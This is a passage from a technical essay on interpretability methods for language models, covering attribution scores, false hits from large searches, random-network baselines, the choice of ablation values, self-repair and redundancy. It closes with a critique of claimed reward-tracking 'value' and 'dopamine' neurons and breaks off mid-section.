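A probe's weights show what is useful to the probe, which may not be what the model uses. Gradient methods start from the model's own output. Let S be the model's score for the correct next word. The gradient ∂S/∂aₙ is the rate at which S changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, and multiplying it by the activation gives

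scoreₙ = aₙ × ∂S/∂aₙ

The score estimates how much S would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Researchers can compute it for every neuron at once by running the network forwards and then backwards, whereas zeroing the neurons of Llama 3 8B one at a time would take 458,752 runs for each text.

The estimate assumes that S changes at a constant rate as a neuron's activation is reduced to zero. Suppose S rises by one point as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. If the activation is 2, a small change does not affect S, so the gradient is 0 and so is the neuron's score. But setting the activation to zero would lower S by one point.

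Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over the whole range:

scoreₙ = aₙ × (average of ∂S/∂aₙ as the activation goes from 0 to aₙ)

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

Dai, Dong and colleagues popularized this method for language models in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they used the probability of "Dublin" as S and approximated the average with 20 steps. A neuron could score well on one prompt because of the prompt's grammar, so they phrased each fact in an average of nearly nine ways and kept neurons that scored well on most of them. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer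 by 29% on average, compared with only 1.5% when they ranked neurons by activation instead.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reported an average of about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. This average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because the researchers had adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. Other researchers later disputed that such neurons store knowledge at all.

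When only one neuron's activation varies, its exact integrated-gradient score equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone. The method therefore gives a low score to a neuron if other neurons can compensate for its loss. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six largely redundant neurons for following "an" with a vowel, and each would score almost zero.

### Grammar neurons in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used integrated gradients to look for neurons tied to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama 3 8B. They began with unfinished sentences from a large collection of British English. They kept a sentence only if the original next word and ten continuations by another language model all belonged to the same category, which left clear cases such as a sentence that can only continue with a noun. Half of the final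 4,800 sentences were for finding neurons, in four steps:

1. For each sentence, they scored the neurons in every layer and kept the top 5%.
2. For each category and layer, they kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often in that top 5%.
3. They counted how often each of these neurons appeared for each category.
4. They kept a neuron if a chi-squared test found that its counts differed from the mix of categories in the data, with p below 0.05.

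This left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1%. The researchers then disabled them on new sentences and recorded how often the category of the next word changed.

| Category | Grammar neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

These neurons clearly matter much more than random ones, but it is less clear that grammar is the reason. The first two steps keep only neurons with a strong influence on many sentences, so disabling them might disrupt the model's predictions in general, and a disrupted model would often switch to another category.

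The neurons that failed the chi-squared test would have made a better comparison group. According to the layer-by-layer counts, 6,623 neurons reached the test and 1,395 failed it, meaning they were influential but showed no significant link to a category. The case for grammar neurons would be much stronger if disabling neurons that passed changed the category far more often than disabling an equal number that failed.

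### Different scores, different neurons

The choice of score can determine which neuron ranks highest. Three imaginary neurons illustrate this for the concept "French". Neuron A is very active but has little influence on the output, while neuron B is less active but has more influence. Neuron C is the one from the example above, whose effect stops growing at an activation of 1.

| Neuron | Mean on French texts | Mean on other texts | Difference in means | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
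|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each score puts a different neuron first, and none of them is miscalculated.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a real case of this when they audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by how specific they appeared to be to Chinese or English, disabled the top-ranked ones, and measured how much the loss rose on new sentences in each language. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that these models have a separate set of neurons for Chinese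 but usually not for English.

They then ranked the neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activation between the languages. The Chinese and English effects were now each significant in seven of the nine. A neuron can be very active on English text without having much effect on the model's output, so the two rankings can differ. Together, the two methods support only the weaker claim that most of these models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other.

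The audit has a similar result for numbers. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a straight line fits their response to the numbers 1 to 40, they found only neurons whose activation keeps rising or falling as the numbers increase. In every model, a score that also allows for curves found neurons that respond most to a number in the middle of the range. A straight-line score could not have ranked these neurons highly, so their absence from the first list was not evidence that the models lacked them.

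### Hits that come from the search itself

Even a well-chosen score will produce false hits if researchers apply it to enough neurons. Suppose no neuron in Llama 3 8B is connected to a concept, and a researcher tests all 458,752 of them at a threshold of p < 0.001. On average, about 459 neurons (0.001 × 458,752) will pass by chance. They may look like a coherent group, because neurons with correlated activations tend to pass together.

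In a well-known 2009 study, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. In one demonstration, researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to an untrained BERT with random weights. Several combinations of its activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive.

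The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 5% in Llama 3 8B, a neuron would need a p-value below 0.05 / 458,752, or about one in nine million. This works, but it is so strict that it can miss neurons with a real but modest link to the concept.

Another remedy is to select neurons on one set of texts and test them on another. If the researcher retests the 459 chance hits on new texts at the same threshold, fewer than one should pass. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons for particular concepts in a representative model, the gap between texts with and without the concept was about 6 standard deviations on the texts used for selection, but only about 2 on held-out texts. Several of the neurons did worse on the held-out texts than neurons selected for made-up concepts.

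Researchers can also measure how good a result the search would produce by chance. They shuffle the labels, so that "French" and "not French" are assigned to texts at random, and then repeat the whole search. A common mistake is to compare the best neuron from the real search with an average or randomly chosen one. The best of 458,752 independent scores made of pure noise would typically be about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the real winner has to beat the winner of each shuffled search. Each repetition must include everything that the researchers did the first time, such as trying several layers or penalties and keeping the best. With B repetitions, the p-value is

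p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that did at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 searches with shuffled labels scores as high as the real search, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. With 20 shuffled searches, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This method also accounts for correlated neurons, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the correlations between neurons.

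### When the texts are too similar

Held-out texts give little protection against misreading a neuron if they come from the same source as the texts used to select it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with unit 221 of BERT's last layer. In a set of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described characters taking out objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Looking at only one of these collections would have given a clear but wrong idea of what the unit does.

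Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two annotators to look for a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated each unit in BERT. Both annotators found one for 20 of 25 units, but also for 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across four collections of sentences, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. The researchers attribute these results to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other.

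These units were residual-stream coordinates, so the numbers may not hold for MLP neurons. The remedy for both is to use several kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict one particular next token, using text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The texts that most activated each neuron came from at least two different parts of the Pile, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. But the study covers only each neuron's highest activations, and a neuron could behave differently at lower ones.

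### What an untrained network already contains

Some misleading results survive shuffled labels, new texts and corrections for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations. The researchers compared the trained model with 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

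A random network can support such a probe because it still gives each word its own vector, and traces of the words in a review remain in the activations after many layers of random mixing. The probe is trained on the correct labels, so it can learn that traces of "awful" go with negative reviews. The link between words and sentiment therefore comes from training the probe rather than from the network. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because the link between "awful" and negative reviews is real.

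A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, such as group 1 for "cat" and group 2 for "run", and trains the probe to predict the labels. No language model could have learned these groups, so a high score must come from the probe memorising the words' labels. Hewitt and Liang found in 2019 that probes can score highly on such tasks, which Cavus and colleagues cite as a reason for caution. A probe's accuracy on the real task is better evidence about the model if it is well above its accuracy on the control task.

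Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, even though they are trained without labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described the features, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When the researchers replaced each token's vector with new noise every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, so the features seem to depend on tokens having consistent vectors.

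However, the features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, in late layers as well as early ones, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe, so a high score for it shows very little about what the model has learned.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe finds real information in a model's activations, while comparing the model with an untrained network tests whether that information comes from the trained layers. Two studies of geography show the difference. Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activations. The probes explained between 43% and 68% of the variation in all 17 models, and almost none when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the activations contain real information about where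 cities are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, that also includes layers with random weights. The vectors that the model looks up for the tokens of a place name, before any layer has run, explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through the random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the original vectors, although by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random layers. In that model, most of the geographic information that a probe can read from the last layer was already in the vectors for the names.

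## What ablation measures and how it misleads

Researchers usually ablate neurons to check whether a model uses the information that a probe has found in a few of them. If the behaviour fails, they conclude that the model relied on those neurons, and if it survives, that it did not. Both conclusions can be wrong. Setting four activations to zero can severely impair a language model even though those activations are almost the same for every text. A model can also perform nearly as well as before after losing a component that was contributing to its answer.

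### Choosing a replacement value

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In this table, a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and x′ is a different input.

| Method | New activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | How does the model do if the unit adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Average of a(x′) over many x′ | How much does the model rely on changes in the unit's activation from input to input? |
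| Resample ablation | a(x′) for one random x′ | How does the model do if the activation belongs to a different input? |
| Optimal ablation | The best constant, a* | How well can the model do with no information from the unit? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the best constant as the one that keeps the model's output closest to normal:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over all x

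Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a* directly, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. Mean ablation sets it to 10, a change of 1. Resample ablation changes it by 0 or 2, and zero ablation changes it by 9 or 11. With any of these methods, later layers can no longer use the neuron to tell the two kinds of input apart. But zero ablation also removes the activation of about 10 that was present on every input, and any damage from that has nothing to do with telling inputs apart.

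Researchers can also choose x′ by hand. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". If x′ is the same sentence with different names, the replacement activation encodes the wrong names but preserves almost all the other information. This works well for short, regular prompts, but many behaviours have no obvious matching input.

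### Lost information and unfamiliar activations

Li and Janson separate two causes of a drop in performance after ablation. In "deletion", later layers lose information about the input. In "spoofing", the replacement value itself causes the drop. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the other activations, producing a combination that never occurred in training and that the network therefore never learned to handle.

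A replacement that doesn't depend on the input removes everything the unit carried about that input, whichever value the researcher picks. If two such replacements cause different damage, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared methods on prompts like the one about Mary and John, ablating the attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. So if zeroing a typical component raised the loss by 1, at least 0.89 of that came from the zero itself rather than from lost information.

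Even with optimal ablation, every possible constant may mislead the model a little. The constant also depends on the task. If nearly all the prompts have the same answer, gradient descent can find a constant that makes that answer more likely, which hides some of the loss.

The choice of replacement value matters even more when researchers ablate many units together. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the units inside the attention layers of Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when each unit was set to its most common value, 50% with mean values, 48% with zeros, 26% with activations from random tokens and 18% with activations from text that another model had written. No method was best in every model they tested.

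### How one zero changes everything else

Normalisation can make a replacement value cause damage far from the ablated unit. If the residual stream is (10, 1, 1, 1), zeroing the 10 cuts the root mean square from 5.07 to 0.87. Normalisation divides by the root mean square, so the untouched entries enter the next block almost six times larger.

Zeroing one of the 1s instead would lower the root mean square only from 5.07 to 5.05. An experimenter comparing the two ablations would find that the first entry matters far more, but could not tell whether the model had lost information or had received the other three entries at the wrong size. If the first entry is close to 10 on every input, mean ablation leaves the vector almost unchanged and causes almost no damage.

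Real models contain vectors like this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few enormous values in the residual streams of many models. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. Sun and colleagues set these values to zero at the layer where they first appear and, in a separate run, to their averages.

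| Model | Condition | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

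Both results are correct, but the two ablations test different things. The models cannot work without these values, yet the values carry almost no information about the text, because they barely change from one text to the next. Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed biases. A researcher who used only zero ablation could report that four numbers are necessary for reasoning, or for any other ability under study.

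One would expect normalisation to cause part of the collapse. In a vector with 4,096 entries, two of them at 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest at about 1, the root mean square is about 47. Zeroing the two large entries lowers it to about 1, so the other entries are about 47 times larger after normalisation when they reach the next block. Disrupted attention may also contribute. Sun and colleagues found that attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, and zeroing those activations would disrupt that pattern.

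The size of an activation does not reliably predict how much damage its removal will do. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing the coordinate with the highest activations from two models. LLaDA-8B, which generates text differently from most language models, fell into repetitive loops on every prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy on maths problems.

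### Super weights

*House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations start inside an MLP layer, and in some models researchers have traced them to a single weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) places one such "super weight" in LLaMA 2 7B at row 2533, column 7890 of an early MLP's output matrix. This weight sets how strongly neuron 7890 writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. Removing one such weight can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude.

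*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that zeroing known super weights was catastrophic in all five models tested, whereas removing the weights of greatest magnitude had no effect. An ablation that used equally large weights as a control would therefore correctly show that a super weight is uniquely important. But it is probably important because it helps produce a constant that the whole network depends on, and these results don't connect it to a particular concept or skill.

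### Neurons that work through normalisation

Some neurons change the normalisation scale as part of their normal function. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how "entropy neurons" in the last layer do this. These neurons have long output vectors, but the model's final matrix maps those vectors almost to zero, so they barely change any token's score directly. Instead, they make the residual stream longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it.

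Suppose the final stream is (3, 4, 0) and the last matrix ignores the third coordinate. The root mean square is 2.9. If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the root mean square rises to 7.5, and every token score is divided by 2.6. A token that led its only rival by 2.6 points now leads by 1 point, so it remains the model's top answer, but its probability falls from 93% to 73%.

Stolfo and colleagues measured this by setting each neuron to its mean and recording the change in loss. This change is the neuron's total effect when the normalisation scale is free to change, and its direct effect when the scale is frozen at its original value. The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total.

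Freezing the scale is a useful check because it removes an artefact for most units, but it hides the main effect of an entropy neuron, so it cannot be the only version of an experiment. Averaging can also hide the effect, because a neuron that lowers confidence raises the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong, and these changes may cancel over a large set of texts. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes. Researchers looking for a signal of expected success might easily pick out an entropy neuron, because ablating it changes the model's confidence but usually not its answer.

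### Handfuls of units that collapse a whole model

Since 2025, several groups have searched for the smallest set of units whose removal wrecks a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input and ranked its units by how much their activations changed. They then set the top units to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units. Most of these units are entries of an MLP layer's output, so they are closer to residual-stream coordinates than to neurons in the strict sense.

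The damage was often extreme. Zeroing three units raised Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, and zeroing seven raised Llama-3.3-70B's from 5.4 to almost 4 million. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Zeroing 1,000 random units, or the 1,000 with the highest activations or gradients, did far less damage.

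Qin and colleagues conclude that these units control core language processing. The benchmark scores add little support for this, because a model that can no longer write readable text will fail any test. GPQA Diamond, one of the seven benchmarks, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means the model was no longer giving usable answers.

The units may instead supply constants, as massive activations do. The search found the same units in a given model whatever text it started from, in five languages, and fine-tuning did not change them, as would be expected of a fixed bias. Qin and colleagues argue that outliers of scale do not explain the collapse because it is the same at three levels of numerical precision, but this mainly rules out rounding errors. Replacing the units' activations with their means would test more directly whether they supply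 constants.

The number of units needed also depends on how researchers search for them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images. Switching off five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7B produce nothing but end-of-text markers. InstructBLIP, with a language model of similar size, needed 1,200 to 10,600, depending on what was in the pictures. The models may differ that much, but Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. A different ranking might have found a much smaller set in InstructBLIP.

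### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

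The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers might also fail without their usual input. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer began to contribute more. In other cases, late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It occurred even though the model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, a common way to make networks robust to such losses.

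Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was partial on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

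Part of this repair requires no other component to react. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges what is left. If S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after ablation, then with everything else held fixed

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale ratio of 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale has restored 0.19 of the 0.5, or 38%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. Zero ablation distorts the scale most. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it could raise the correct token's score when the head had been supporting that token.

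### Backups or brakes

Self-repair may simply occur because another component was already counteracting the ablated one, without the model detecting damage or calling on a backup. Suppose component P adds 1 point to a token's score, and a later component N responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without P, N subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3 although P's direct effect was 1. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a case in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads supply the name "John" in prompts like the one above. After researchers removed the three heads, two later heads that normally lower the scores of such names accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

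To tell a backup from a brake, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied how much of a signal they removed. They asked four models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They measured each change to a core neuron as a dose:

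λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original statement, a′ is its activation on the opposite statement, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the new value. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to m, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 replaces it with a′.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation gives λ = 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2. Setting the neuron to zero therefore pushes it well past its usual value for "false", rather than just deleting the signal for "true". On another pair of statements, zero ablation could give a quite different λ.

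A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. A brake should ease off in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines for 68 of the 81 later units they tested:

contribution to the verdict = constant + γλ

For 52 units γ was negative, which makes them brakes, or "counterweights". For example, a unit with a constant of 0.5 and γ = −2.5 contributes −2 in the intact model, 0.5 at dose 0 and 3 at dose −1. It would look like a backup to someone who tried only one ablation. Lines that the researchers fitted to three doses also predicted two other doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation. γ tended to be larger in magnitude when the unit's input weights lined up with what the core neuron writes, as one would expect if the connection existed before the ablation.

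This is good evidence for brakes in these models, but Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output vectors were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their audit, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The tasks, units and measures all differ, so both figures could be right.

Self-repair also makes it unclear what "important" should mean. If later layers fully make up for an ablated component, its total effect is zero. That is the right measure for predicting how the model behaves without the component, but it is misleading about how the intact model reached its answer.

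Ablation sometimes improves a model's performance. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models and looked for neurons that respond to the agent in a sentence (whoever performs the action). Ablating these neurons harmed the smaller models but improved the larger ones. Neurons that respond to times mattered in models of every size. An ablation result from one model may therefore be reversed in a larger one.

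### When one unit can stand in for another

Ablating units one at a time works well only if their effects are additive. Suppose a behaviour depends on two units, A and B. In an OR arrangement either unit is enough, in an AND arrangement both are necessary, and in an additive arrangement each contributes half of the effect.

| Arrangement | Lost without A | Lost without B | Sum of the two | Lost without both | Regained by restoring only A |
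|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AND | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% | 0% |
| Additive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If either of two units is enough to produce a behaviour (OR), removing one at a time has no effect, and a researcher might discard both. If the behaviour needs both units (AND), removing either one eliminates it, so each unit appears to account for all of the behaviour and the effects sum to 200%. These percentages correctly measure the effect of each removal, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour each unit contributes.

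A gated neuron acts as a simple AND, because setting either its gate or its second factor to zero removes the whole activation. Measured by ablation, each factor is 100% responsible for the activation, so it makes no sense to ask in which of the two it is located.

Qin and colleagues' four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B are a clear OR, because any one of them is enough to keep the model working. The researchers tested every combination of the four. The intact model's perplexity was 17.9. It stayed below 19 with any one unit removed and below 25 with any three removed, but jumped to about 1.6 million with all four removed. These results fit redundancy better than the researchers' description of a tightly coupled circuit in which each unit depends on the others, since removing one unit should have broken such a circuit. The six neurons that make a model follow "an" with a vowel have the same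 pattern. Redundancy may also partly explain why researchers have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

Automated searches can miss redundant units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a toy one-layer model with two attention heads feeding an OR, and none of them found both heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes combining removal with restoration. Restoring one unit in a fully ablated model reveals an OR, because either unit alone brings the behaviour back. Restoring one unit of an AND has no effect, but removing either unit from the intact model stops the behaviour. When two units contribute additively, each test shows part of the effect.

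### A protocol for testing a located unit

If ablating a few neurons that seem to carry a concept damages the expected behaviour, researchers can run further tests to find out why.

An ablation should first be compared with a disturbance of the same size in the same place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, made this comparison in image classifiers. Setting a block's output to its mean adds a disturbance to the residual stream, such as (3, 0, −1, 0). For comparison, they instead added shuffled versions, such as (0, −1, 0, 3), which have the same length but no longer match what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones lowered it by almost exactly as much. In DeiT-Small, another classifier, real ablations lowered accuracy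 by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the comparison can detect lost content when there is some.

A single neuron has only one activation and nothing to shuffle, so researchers need other neurons as controls. These should come from the same layer, and ablating them should cause a disturbance of the same size as ablating the chosen neuron. Under zero ablation, that size is the magnitude of the activation times the length of the neuron's output vector. Under mean ablation, it is the activation's distance from its mean times that length. Controls therefore have to match in variance as well as magnitude. A random neuron whose activation hardly varies is a poor control under mean ablation, because replacing its activation with the mean changes almost nothing.

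Researchers can also compare ablations that do equal overall damage. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons with unusually distributed inputs in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these neurons, about 1% of each layer, they set negative gate inputs to zero and left positive ones alone. This raised perplexity sharply and made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They had to alter 20–50% of each layer to raise perplexity as much using the least unusual neurons, yet the models' grammar stayed largely intact. This is strong evidence that the unusual neurons matter for grammar in particular, because both interventions damaged the models' overall predictions equally.

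Next, researchers should repeat the ablation with several replacement values, both with the normalisation scale free to change and with it frozen. If replacing the unit's activation with zero causes a collapse but replacing it with its mean has no effect, the network probably needs the unit as a constant. If the damage persists under mean and optimal ablation and exceeds the damage from ablating matched controls, it more likely comes from lost information.

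A dose curve is more informative than any single replacement. The researcher moves the activation in small steps from its normal value a towards the replacement r:

new activation = a + t(r − a), with t rising from 0 to 1

If a behaviour weakens steadily as a unit's activation changes within its natural range, the behaviour probably depends on the unit's value. If performance holds until the activation leaves that range and then collapses, the more likely cause is that the network was not trained with such activations.

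Joint ablations test for redundancy. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 candidate neurons, so researchers usually have to group the neurons by layer, by function or by how often they are active together. In the MambaVision models, Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. The effects compounded much less when the same blocks received shuffled disturbances. Testing the blocks one at a time had therefore missed most of their joint contribution.

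Restoration reverses the ablation experiment. A researcher can run the model on the Mary and John prompt with different names, put back one component's activation from the original prompt, and check whether the model predicts "John" again. If it does, the component carries enough information about the name for the rest of the model to use, which ablation can't show. If it doesn't, the evidence is weaker, because the model may need another component restored at the same time.

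Finally, researchers should test the ablation on tasks that ought not to depend on the concept. If ablating a few "reward" coordinates lowers a maths score, the result means little until the same ablation has been tried on simple recall, grammar and ordinary text. Even a clear difference between tasks may only reflect their difficulty, since one wrong token can ruin a long maths solution. If an ablation gives each token an extra 1% chance of a fatal error, a one-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time and a 200-token solution only 13% of the time, even though the damage per token is the same. The unrelated tasks therefore need to be about as long and as hard as the one under study.

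## The claim that a few "value" and "dopamine" neurons carry reward

Some neurons in the brain track how valuable an outcome is likely to be, while dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues argue that language models have counterparts to both, which they call value neurons and dopamine neurons. They published their paper in February 2026 and later revised it heavily, adding control experiments and changing the method for the dopamine neurons.

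In both versions, these "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons, so "value coordinates" and "dopamine coordinates" are more accurate names. The main ablations are on a version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, so one per cent of a layer is about 36 coordinates.

The case for value coordinates rests on four findings. A probe can predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be correct. The probe needs only about 1% of the coordinates. Mostly the same coordinates are found across different datasets and related models. Setting them to zero ruins the model's accuracy on maths problems. These findings look sound as measurements, but each has possible explanations that don't involve a reward subsystem.

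### Training the probe

Most of the models are versions of Qwen2.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, using rewards for correct answers. Xu and colleagues had a model answer each problem once, recorded the residual stream after a chosen layer at every token, and gave the response a reward of 1 or 0. They then trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units and a single output, the predicted state value.

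A simple way to train such a probe is to have it predict the final reward. Xu and colleagues used temporal-difference learning instead, which minimises the sum of the squared TD errors over the response:

loss = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_T²

If the probe gives one state a value of 0.4 and the next state 0.8, training pulls the two values together. Only the last error includes the actual reward, so information about the outcome spreads backwards from the end of the response. The discount factor of 0.99999 has little effect, since a reward 500 tokens away keeps 99.5% of its value.

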